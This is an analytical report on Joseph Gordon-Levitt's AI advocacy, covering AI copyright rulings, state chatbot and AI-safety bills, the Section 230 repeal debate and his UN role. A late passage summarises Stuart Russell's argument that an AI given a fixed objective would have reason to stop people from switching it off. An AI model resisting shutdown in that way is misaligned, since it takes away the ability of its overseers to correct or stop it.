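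Judge Vince Chhabria then ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use so transformative that the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no real evidence of such harm. But he thought authors with better evidence could often win, because AI can flood a market with competing books.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the AI company. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found that Ross Intelligence, a legal search startup, had infringed the copyright of Thomson Reuters, the owner of the research service Westlaw. Ross had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to train its AI, and the writers copied many of the memos' legal questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in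 *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross had used the material for "a highly similar purpose" and had hoped to compete directly with its owner.

Ross's lawyer had warned the judges that the case called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. The judges called it an ordinary copyright case and noted that Ross's AI was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing court opinions.

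The ruling's importance for chatbots is disputed. Madigan (2026) sides with copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Much will depend on whether a chatbot competes with the works it learned from. One that summarises the news competes quite directly with newspapers, but it is harder to show that a chatbot competes with a novelist whose book was one of millions in its training data. The decision binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, mainly those in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

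A larger test is under way in New York, where newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that the training was fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief opposing OpenAI's request to win without a trial, argues that a healthy market in training licences already exists, so companies that train without a licence deprive creators of real income. This argument is decent but partly circular, because companies buy some of those licences in case the courts rule against them.

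### Europe

Since 2019, EU law has had a "text and data mining" exception, which lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't opted out. Creators therefore have to object in advance, whereas Gordon-Levitt wants companies to ask first.

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that an OpenAI model contained copies of song lyrics and that the exception did not cover them. GEMA had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. The ruling helps people whose work a model has memorised, but models do not memorise most of what they learn from.

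The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, in which a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the court, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He indicated that training involves copying but that a copyright exception can cover it. He also advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

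He was less favourable to Google on live searches, where he thought a chatbot that retrieves and reuses news articles to answer questions may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. His opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges follow it, publishers will have their strongest claim over live searches, where attribution is also easiest.

### Objections and replies

AI companies often argue that training is like learning, and nobody pays for having learned from a book. Alsup found this persuasive and compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works. Gordon-Levitt says he likes people to remix his work but wants a share if they make money from it. Taken literally, this means a young director who learned the craft from his films would owe him a share, which he surely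 doesn't intend. He needs something like Chhabria's point about scale to explain why a company should pay when a person doesn't have to.

Another objection is that paying creators would let China win the race to build advanced AI. Gordon-Levitt says he heard this from a Silicon Valley figure at a private meeting. He accepts that democracies need to compete with China, but he expects AI to advance gradually, without a single decisive moment like the bombing of Hiroshima. That doesn't quite answer the objection, since a country can also fall behind gradually. A better reply is that sharing some revenue need not slow research much, though that depends on the size of the share.

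The worry that payment would favour large companies is more serious. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion, but most startups could not. Ross, a now-defunct startup founded by three students, lost to a much larger company that had trained an AI search tool on the same headnotes. Charging a percentage of revenue would help, because a company with few sales would pay little. Small companies can also license the data they train on. Moonvalley did so for its video generator Marey, although No Film School warns that such tools can cost more.

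Finally, most creators would receive very little. At $10 a year, a creator would need 300 years to receive what Anthropic is paying for a single book, and paying 100 million people $1,000 a year each would cost $100 billion annually. Gordon-Levitt replies that he is defending the principle that creative work should earn something when other people profit from it. But a few dollars a year would give people little reason to create and would not replace a lost job. The case for payment is much stronger for professional writers, musicians and news organisations, whose work AI companies can identify and may compete with. Payments could start with collective licences and fees for live searches, before anyone solves data attribution.

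## Which laws has he campaigned for, and what became of them?

Gordon-Levitt has put most of his lobbying effort into a California bill on chatbots and children, a Utah bill on AI safety plans, and a bill in Congress to repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online services. None of the three has become law. (He has promoted others more briefly. His newsletter, *Joe's Journal*, includes a short video for a California bill that would make AI companies disclose the data they trained on.)

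| Bill | Main effect | His position | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Safety rules for companion chatbots | Called it a "do-nothing bill" | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 1064, California | No companion chatbots for children unless the makers could rule out certain harms | Supported it | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| HB 286, Utah | Published safety and child protection plans from large AI developers | Testified for it | Died in the Utah House in March 2026 |
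| Sunset Section 230 Act, US Congress | Repeal of Section 230 after two years | Spoke for it in Washington | Not passed |

### California, October 2025

On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be fooled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind the child every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

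AB 1064 would have gone further by barring companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with them.

Gordon-Levitt attacked both decisions in a video. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'* quotes him as saying that the vetoed bill would have held the companies' "feet to the fire" and made them improve their products for children. He thought the bill Newsom signed was full of loopholes.

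Gordon-Levitt had a point about loopholes in SB 243, because its extra protections for children apply only when the company knows the user's age, and children can lie about their age. But "do-nothing" is too harsh for a law that lets people sue. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened the bill.

Technology trade groups opposed AB 1064 as too broad. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he shared its aim but feared it would lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". The fear was reasonable, since developers can make a chatbot's bad replies unlikely but can rarely rule them out. Whether a ban would have been bad depends on the chatbot, because a homework helper is useful to a child and a simulated girlfriend is less clearly so.

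Gordon-Levitt had a different explanation for the veto. He said that Newsom, whom he expected to run for president, was scared of political funds worth hundreds of millions of dollars that Google, Meta and OpenAI had just launched to attack candidates who might regulate AI. The funds were real, but he got some of the backers wrong. Meta had set up its own, while the largest of the others took money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally. His only evidence that the funds had influenced Newsom was the timing. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom had signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans, despite opposition from parts of the industry.

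### Utah, January 2026

Gordon-Levitt testified for Utah's House Bill 286 on 27 January 2026, while he was in the state for the Sundance film festival. The sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google. National groups that had worked with Fiefia on the bill put the two men in touch, according to Deseret News (2026).

HB 286 applied to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fell on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Better Utah, a policy group that tracks state bills, summarises what these large developers would have had to do:

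- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use
- publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a new model
- report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger
- give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns, and not punish them for it

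As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defined a catastrophe as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The child protection plan covered chatbots with at least a million monthly users. It had to address the risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or "severe emotional distress". Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

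Gordon-Levitt spoke for about four minutes. He told the committee that AI companies had only one guiding principle, making money, and that there were more laws on making and selling a sandwich than on AI. The comparison was somewhat out of date, because Utah had required companies to disclose the use of generative AI since 2024, and SB 243 and SB 53 had taken effect in California that month. His argument for HB 286 was also weaker than he suggested. If companies care only about money, requiring them to publish a safety plan will not change that, although the fines and whistleblower protections might make them more careful.

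KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies* reports that two groups spoke against the bill. Andrew Wood of TechNet, a technology trade group, called it "overly prescriptive and untested" and said it would make Utah a national outlier. May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a Utah non-profit, objected that the bill let AI companies decide what "severe emotional distress" meant. Kennedy's objection was stronger, though the bill's comparison with a reckless human would have excluded ordinary upsets. Much of the bill resembled California's SB 53, so Utah would have been an outlier mainly in asking for child protection plans.

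The committee approved the bill by eight votes to none. Several lawmakers left other meetings to have their picture taken with Gordon-Levitt.

### How the Utah bill died

On 4 February Gordon-Levitt published *Child Safety Before Profit*, a post celebrating the committee's vote. The next day the House "circled" the bill, meaning it postponed debate. On 12 February the White House sent Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the state Senate, a one-sentence memo titled *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It called the bill "unfixable" and said it went against the administration's AI agenda, but gave no reasons.

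The bill never got a final vote. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and struck its enacting clause on 6 March, according to the legislative record in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but it never left the House.)

The White House probably had a lot to do with this. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) misdates the memo, which came a week after the House set the bill aside, not a few days before. But federal officials had already been pressing Fiefia by telephone or in person. In mid-February, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they had spent about two weeks urging him to drop the bill, and that one official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

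Utah's Republican leaders gave their own reasons. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood federal concern about a state writing rules on national security. Cullimore said that Utah had previously regulated particular uses of AI, whereas this bill would shape the technology itself. Fiefia denied that it would. His bill did not specify how developers should build a model, but it required them to assess and publish the model's risks before release, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as regulating development.

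President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws had exempted child safety protections. That exemption might have saved the half of HB 286 that dealt with child safety. The other half, on weapons and cyberattacks, had little to do with children, and Schultz complained that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids".

Nine bereaved parents asked the state's leaders to reconsider, writing that they knew "at devastating cost, what happens when bills like this die", according to Deseret News (2026). One of them, Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Utah, believes that TikTok's recommendations drove her son Mason to suicide in 2022. HB 286 would not have covered TikTok's feed, but the parents saw the same pattern starting again with chatbots. Fiefia told colleagues about a case closer to the bill, that of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents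 are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

A narrower bill, Fiefia's HB 438, covered only companion chatbots and would have required them to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a person. Schultz supported it and the House passed it 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 15 to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA (2026). It is therefore doubtful that HB 286 would have become law even without the White House memo.

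Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, revived some of its ideas in September 2026 when he called on Congress to require safety reports and protect whistleblowers, as Gehrke (2026) reports in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote and is now a senator-elect, so he could try again in 2027.

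Congress may block some of the state laws he campaigns for. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which made up most of HB 286. It would leave state rules protecting minors in place. One of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would also let more protective state laws stand.

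### The bill to end Section 230

Eight days after testifying in Utah, Gordon-Levitt was in Washington to support the Sunset Section 230 Act. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had introduced it in December 2025. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, without a replacement.

Gordon-Levitt published the speech in *Senators are people too*, where he says he was invited by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. He said he was there mainly as a father, and that the harm to the children in the photographs around him "might have been prevented" if technology companies had known people could sue them. He called the repeal a "right first step" that would not solve everything, and said he wanted the Senate to pass it 100 to 0.

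One of the parents was Bridgette Noring, whose son Devin died of fentanyl poisoning after he connected with a drug dealer on Snapchat. She said that repeal would end "blanket immunity without responsibility", according to Courthouse News' *10 Things I Hate About Section 230*. The parents want to be able to make the company defend its conduct in court, as they could if a car or a toy had killed their child. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, so parents might learn what it knew about the danger.

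Richard Gephardt, who led the House Democrats when Congress passed Section 230, also spoke and said he regretted voting for it. He said that the platforms had described themselves in 1996 as a "dumb pipe" for other people's content, and that Congress had not foreseen algorithms that would turn them into "hate and outrage machines".

### What Section 230 does

Before 1996, American courts decided online defamation cases using rules made for older media. A newspaper is a publisher and can be liable for a false letter it prints, while a bookshop is a distributor and is normally liable only if it knew or should have known what was in the book.

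In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter's claims about its competitor because, like a bookshop, CompuServe had carried the newsletter without reviewing it. In 1995 a New York court reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, after an anonymous user of Prodigy's message boards accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. The judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it removed offensive posts to keep its boards suitable for families.

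Together, the cases gave online services a reason not to moderate, and Congress passed Section 230 to remove that reason. Under the law's main rule, a court may not treat an online service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A second rule protects services that remove material in good faith. The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims, and since 2018 it has had an exception for sex trafficking.

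Suppose a woman runs a small forum about home repairs, and a user falsely posts that a named local roofer steals from his customers. The roofer can sue the user, but if he sues the owner, Section 230 requires the court to dismiss the case, even if he had already told her the post was false. This protects her, but it can be very hard on him because the user may be anonymous or have no money, and the owner can leave the post up.

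After a repeal, ordinary defamation law would apply to the owner. Because she moderates the forum, a court might treat her as a publisher, as one did Prodigy. Even if it treated her as a distributor, she could be liable for leaving the post up after the roofer complained. The roofer would have a real remedy. But she has no good way to find out whether he steals, and she loses nothing by deleting the post, so she would probably delete it even if the accusation were true.

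The law protects Facebook in the same way, but Facebook has lawyers and an algorithm that might show the accusation to half the town.

### Algorithms and chatbots

American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. The Supreme Court left the question undecided in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 (Brookings, 2023). In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit allowed a mother to sue TikTok over a "blackout challenge" that its algorithm had shown her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges considered the recommendation TikTok's own speech. Other appeals courts have held that recommending users' posts is part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects.

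Parents can also sometimes sue over a product's design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after a fatal high-speed crash. Gordon-Levitt was therefore wrong to suggest in Washington that Section 230 makes suing these companies impossible. The law does make suing them much harder, and cases like Noring's, in which a dealer uses an app to reach a teenager, are among the hardest.

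The law fits chatbots badly. If a chatbot invents the story about the roofer, no other person has provided it. Section 230 also defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, which seems to describe a company whose software composes the sentence. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the argument in *Gonzalez*.

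AI companies have a better argument when a chatbot closely summarises a page someone else wrote or repeats what the user typed. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this question. In the early cases, AI companies have mostly relied on other defences. OpenAI won a Georgia suit in 2025 under ordinary defamation law, after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. When a mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her son's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words.

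Repealing Section 230 would therefore probably do little about AI companions, which worry Gordon-Levitt as much as social media does. The California and Utah bills were better aimed at that problem.

### The backlash

The most detailed criticism came from Mike Masnick, founder of the technology policy site Techdirt. In Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026), he says Gordon-Levitt takes the subject seriously but has listened to the wrong people.

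Gordon-Levitt argued in the speech that websites in 1996 were neutral, like telephone companies, and that the law no longer suits platforms that choose what to amplify. Masnick replies that Congress wrote the law for services that were not neutral, and the Prodigy case shows he is right. But the law may still be a poor fit for today's feeds, because removing abuse from a message board is very different from choosing most of what a billion people see.

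Masnick also argues that repeal would strengthen the largest companies. By his estimate, getting a weak lawsuit dismissed under Section 230 costs $100,000 to $200,000, while winning the same case under the First Amendment costs $5 million or more. Meta can pay that but a small competitor cannot, and the owner of the home repair forum could not afford even a Section 230 dismissal. The estimates are rough, and he says the lower one comes from lawyers he knows, but the general point is hard to dispute.

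The big companies regularly rely on Section 230, including against families who sue over harm to children, so he goes too far when he says they don't need it. The First Amendment would not always be an adequate defense, because it gives limited protection to false and damaging statements about private people like the roofer.

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers internet culture, wrote in the description of her podcast episode *Joseph Gordon-Levitt's Internet Censorship Crusade* (Lorenz, 2026) that he was pushing a bill to "END free speech on the internet" and had "absolutely no idea what he's talking about". She expected repeal to wipe out independent platforms and spaces for LGBTQ people, and preferred to restrain large companies through antitrust and privacy law. The claim about ending free speech is an exaggeration, since Congress cannot override the First Amendment with an ordinary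 bill. But platforms may legally delete whatever they like, and repeal would give them a reason to delete more.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, hosted an open letter to Gordon-Levitt that made this argument about young people in particular. The signatories argued that platforms would remove anything on "tricky topics" such as depression or gender identity to avoid lawsuits, and that teenagers with unsupportive families would lose advice and friends they could not find elsewhere. They also objected to his allies, above all the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, formerly called Morality in Media, which they described as homophobic and intent on censorship. They asked him to cut ties with it and withdraw his support for the bill.

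Noring had said that repeal would not affect anyone's First Amendment rights, and strictly speaking she was right, but the letter is about what companies would do to protect themselves. Both sides are trying to keep vulnerable teenagers alive. The parents have seen what can happen when a platform has too little reason to remove something dangerous, and the letter's signatories fear that repeal would lead platforms to remove too much.

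### Reform or repeal?

Gordon-Levitt answered his critics on 11 February in a video, *Explaining My Section 230 Speech*. He said he wanted to reform Section 230 and was "not in favor of eliminating all of the protections that it affords". HitRecord had been a small business that hosted other people's work, and he accepted that liability for everything its users posted could have bankrupted it. He said he still supported the bill because lobbyists had killed earlier reforms, and he understood its deadline as a strategy to force technology companies to negotiate.

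This was a large change from the speech, in which he had not mentioned keeping any of the protections. It is also a gamble, because if Congress failed to agree on a replacement within two years, the whole law would lapse, and small sites would suffer most. A company like Meta might prefer that to a tough new law aimed at its algorithms. Masnick adds that Congress did change Section 230 in 2018, when it added the sex trafficking exception with Meta's support. He says the exception closed online spaces that sex workers had used and did not make the large platforms any better.

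Gordon-Levitt took his preferred reform from an article by Jaron Lanier, Audrey Tang and the political scientist Allison Stanger. They distinguish free speech, meaning what a person says, from "commercial amplification", meaning a platform's use of algorithms to spread it for advertising revenue. He would protect free speech but let people sue over commercial amplification. As Masnick points out, Gordon-Levitt was wrong to say that Section 230 divides the world into publishers and carriers, but the proposal does not depend on that claim.

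It has a different legal problem. American courts give less protection to commercial speech, but that category mainly covers advertising, and a newspaper keeps its full rights even though it exists to make money. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that choosing and arranging posts in a feed can also be protected expression. So the First Amendment might block some rules on algorithms even if Section 230 were repealed.

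In November 2025, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had already introduced a bill closer to what he describes. The Algorithm Accountability Act would let people sue large social media companies over injuries and deaths that their recommendation algorithms foreseeably caused, while small forums would keep their protection. Gordon-Levitt could have backed this bill without later having to explain that he did not want what it would do.

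On 14 March, three days before the UN announced his appointment, Gordon-Levitt published a 48-minute conversation with Cody Venzke and Olivia Carville about Section 230 and "the best ways to hold Big Tech accountable". Venzke is a lawyer who works on privacy and technology at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to the organisation. Masnick lists the ACLU among the groups that have mobilised people against changes to Section 230. Carville is a Bloomberg reporter who has investigated how social media harms children and has followed families who sued the companies. The choice of guests suggests that he took the criticism seriously, since in Washington he had shared the stage only with supporters of repeal.

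Section 230 remains in force. Durbin's bill had no hearing scheduled when Gordon-Levitt spoke for it, and it will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, another senator would have to reintroduce it with Graham, because Durbin is retiring from the Senate that day.

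## What has he done since the appointment, and is it consistent with the role?

In the nearly nine months since the announcement, Gordon-Levitt has done a few small things for the UN in public and rather more on his own. The two can be hard to tell apart because other people use his UN title when describing work he did without the UN.

| Date in 2026 | What he did | For the UN? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Statement and launch video for the appointment | Yes |
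| June | Answered questions about Dialog; added to the cast of his film about AI | No |
| 6–7 July | Video message to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yes |
| 27 August | Appeared on *TIME*'s list of influential people in AI | No |
| Mid-September | Spoke at *TIME*'s AI dinner | No |
| 30 September | Instagram video about an AI-generated "actress" | No |
| Reported 10 October | Visited the UN and gave *The New York Times* an interview on the way in | The visit, yes |
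| 14–18 December | IGF annual meeting in Nairobi | Not yet clear if he will attend |

### Work for the UN

His first known work after the launch was a video message to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new annual meeting on AI, in Geneva in July. UN Web TV's *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* runs for two minutes and 42 seconds. In it he calls for AI policies that are effective, enforceable and fair. Hardly any delegate would object to that in public. Only "enforceable" is at all demanding, and he presumably meant it for the governments taking part, since they can enforce policies and the meeting cannot.

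He has also been back to the UN in person. The A.V. Club reported on 10 October that *The New York Times* had asked him to film himself on his phone before he addressed world leaders about AI. The A.V. Club does not name or date the meeting, and no account of what he told the leaders has been found.

The standard for Goodwill Ambassadors is three activities a year. Gordon-Levitt has done exactly three if one counts the launch, the message and the visit, though counting the launch is generous because it was about him.

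In March, the United Nations put the most emphasis on outreach through local forums, especially in developing countries. There is no public sign that Gordon-Levitt has started this part of the job.

He could have taken part in the local and regional meetings that the Internet Governance Forum lists throughout the year, including one in Canberra on 22 and 23 September and one for Latin America and the Caribbean in Fortaleza, Brazil, from 4 to 6 November. Canberra would have suited him because he had praised Australia's social media law in front of the General Assembly. No evidence has emerged that he attended either meeting or sent a message. He may have spoken to organisers in private, and as an unpaid volunteer with a film to make, he cannot attend every meeting. But he made a video for Geneva, and one for Fortaleza need not have taken longer.

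The forum's first annual meeting since his appointment will run from 14 to 18 December in Nairobi. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026* advertises more than 250 sessions and over 9,000 participants from at least 165 countries. As of 5 December it was unclear whether he would take part. If he does, he will at last be doing UN work in a developing country, among the people whose views the UN asked him to amplify.

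### "Don't listen to an actor"

*The New York Times* opened its interview by asking why anyone should listen to an actor about AI. Gordon-Levitt called it a "very fair question" and answered, "Don't listen to an actor." He told viewers to read *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, to look up Yoshua Bengio, and to read posts by people who work on AI safety and policy. He said that viewers who did not want to read all that could listen to him as "a shortcut", because he had read it.

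It is a good answer because he does not claim expertise and names people who have it. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Bengio's work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. The answer also describes the UN role quite accurately, since the IGF wants him to explain policy debates, not add his own research. He told the *Times* that much of the work ahead is communication, which actors and filmmakers do for a living.

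His shortcut only partly leads to the same conclusion, though. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that the usual way of building AI is dangerous in itself. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, which will always leave something out because people cannot write down everything they care about. A capable enough machine would pursue the objective anyway, and would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Bengio has also warned that people could lose control of advanced AI.

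In the same interview, Gordon-Levitt said that an AI is nothing to be scared of and that the public should worry about its makers instead (Ray, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). Russell and Bengio also worry about the people building AI, and Bengio often talks about concentrated power. But the problem Russell's book describes would remain even if well-intentioned people ran every AI company, and someone who took the shortcut instead of reading the book would miss this main argument.

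When asked what worried him most, he said that reducing his concerns to "one sound bite of fear" was part of the problem, and that the real worries were more complicated and more boring. He then named the decline of democracy and of human empathy, and said that AI companies were betting on taking over the entire economy, which "would be totalitarianism".

His claim has some basis, since OpenAI's charter defines the technology the company is trying to build as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But a company could do most of the world's work and still pay taxes, obey courts and face elected governments. Totalitarianism would require those checks to fail as well. They might, but just after declining to give a sound bite, he gave one instead of explaining how.

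He was hopeful when the *Times* asked whether the UN could regulate AI effectively worldwide. A UN advocate could hardly have answered otherwise, but he had written much the same in January, before his appointment.

### Campaigning on his own account

On 27 August, *TIME* named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI. About two and a half weeks later, at the magazine's third annual TIME100 AI Impact Dinner, he made his most quoted remark of the year, saying that today's AI companies are operating in such a way that "the law should be ..." (Io Dodds, 2026, *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*).

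On 30 September he posted an Instagram video about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character whose makers promote it as an actress. He argued that a performance needs a performer, so Norwood cannot be an actor. Lavin (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck*, explains that both characters exist because of artists' work. The comparison is better than it sounds, because a person voiced Donald Duck and nobody thought the character should be paid. Gordon-Levitt has an obvious interest in the matter as an actor, but the video falls well within the concern for creative workers that the UN said it valued in him.

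He has continued his commercial work alongside this. In June, Toni Collette and three others joined the cast of his Netflix film about AI (Tomar, 2026, *MCU Star, Toni Collette, & 2 More Cast*). The conflict of interest is small for now, but it will grow if he promotes the film during his term, because he will still be the UN's advocate on AI when he gives interviews about it.

The clearest case of his UN role being confused with his own advocacy came from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, which gave him an award for advocacy on AI and introduced him by his UN title. It then listed his recent attack on Meta's chatbots, his support for the Utah bill and his call to repeal Section 230. He did none of these for the UN, and the attack on Meta came months before he had any UN role. The UN has never called for the repeal of Section 230, though a reader of the citation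 would probably conclude that it wants this. Gordon-Levitt now says he wants something milder than repeal.

### The Dialog list

In June, *Wired* reported that hundreds of names connected with Dialog had become public. Dialog holds private, off-the-record conferences for people in politics, technology, the media and entertainment. Its founders include Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. *The Hollywood Reporter* identified Gordon-Levitt and other film people among the names the next day, and he replied on Instagram a day later.

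According to Westword, a Denver newspaper, Gordon-Levitt appears in a leaked directory of 113 people supposedly affiliated with Dialog. The leak also included a separate list of 222 people registered for a retreat. A directory listing does not show what someone did at Dialog or how often they went, but Gordon-Levitt has said that he attended two conferences.

He denied that he had ever met or dealt with Thiel, and wrote that from what he had read they were "political and ideological opposites". The A.V. Club also quotes him explaining that he went because trying to influence the future of technology means getting to know all kinds of people, and "sometimes it's productive to engage with those we oppose".

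TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Addresses Ties to Peter Thiel's Secret Society* describes the conference as "run by" Thiel, which is probably wrong. Straight Arrow's *Where Peter Thiel's secret network is placing blame for data leak* reports that the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who attended in 2018 and 2022, said he understood that Thiel was no longer involved by then. The actor Sophia Bush, another guest, said she had since learned that Thiel had not been involved for about fifteen years. Both had reason to distance themselves from him, but their accounts agree with each other and with Gordon-Levitt's.

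His defence is partly reasonable. The IGF works on the same principle, and he had made good use of it in Norway, but anyone can register for the IGF and read the transcripts afterwards. Gordon-Levitt told the *Times* in October that he did not want fast-moving businesses to "design the future by themselves". A closed conference where executives meet politicians and celebrities is a mild version of what he objects to. The public learned that he had been to two of them only through a leak.

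None of this breaks the published terms of his UN role. The terms cover invitations he receives as Global Advocate, and he has not said when the two conferences took place, so both may have been before his appointment.

### Symbol or platform?

His appointment drew some mockery and a little serious criticism. On the day it was announced, Combs described it as an expansion of "a recent foray into technology activism", which is fairly neutral but shows that outsiders thought the UN had given a title to a campaigner. The A.V. Club later called him a "humble champion", and did not mean it as praise.

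*Reason*, an American libertarian magazine, made the most substantial objection. It called the role probably symbolic, but also a platform for regulating speech. The role is symbolic in the sense that he has no formal power, but it could still be a platform because a title can bring attention.

In March, *Reason* had grounds to worry about speech. Gordon-Levitt had most recently campaigned to repeal Section 230, and repeal would have given platforms a reason to delete lawful posts. But nothing he is known to have done for the UN since then has concerned what people may say online. His message to Geneva was about AI. A libertarian might answer that rules on chatbots are also rules on speech, as at least one chatbot company has argued in court. That is a fair argument against some rules, such as limits on what a chatbot may tell an adult about politics, but a much weaker one against requiring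 a company to test its model before release or to pay for the books it trained on.

### Can a UN advocate say that companies should be shut down?

Whether his remark at the *TIME* dinner fits the impartiality the IGF asks of him depends partly on what he meant.

He almost certainly does not want the authorities to close every AI company, though that is what his words literally mean. He often says that the technology can do a great deal of good, and according to *TIME*'s headline, he called on government to "shut down and regulate" the companies, which would make little sense if none were left to regulate. More likely he meant that they should close until they fix their problems, as a restaurant does after failing a health inspection.

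Governments have done this to AI services. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority enforced the country's privacy law by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and nobody accused Italy of partisanship. ChatGPT went offline there and came back about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check.

Even on this milder reading, the remark was too sweeping. "Today's AI companies" includes those that license their training data, as he wants them all to do. He also assumed that the companies are breaking the law, or would be under any decent law, but American courts have so far disagreed with each other about the practice he objects to most.

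The main argument that he went too far is that companies are supposed to take part in the Internet Governance Forum "on an equal footing" with everyone else, and the forum expects its Global Advocate to reinforce that. This is awkward when the forum's best-known representative has said that the law should be closing those companies down. They might reasonably wonder whether the forum has already made up its mind.

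UN member states have also never asked for anything like it, and the US government already wants the UN to stay out of digital policy. A UN advocate who wants American companies shut down gives Washington an easy example to complain about.

There is also a good case that criticising AI companies is consistent with the UN's impartiality. UN officials usually use the word to mean that the organisation does not favour one state, or one side in a conflict, over another, not that it has no opinions. UN peacekeepers, for example, have to treat the warring parties alike but need not be neutral about their own mandate. Secretary-General António Guterres has been at least as harsh about fossil fuel companies. In June 2024 he called them the "godfathers of climate chaos" and urged every country to ban their advertising. If the head of the UN can do that and remain impartial, an unpaid advocate can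 probably criticise AI companies.

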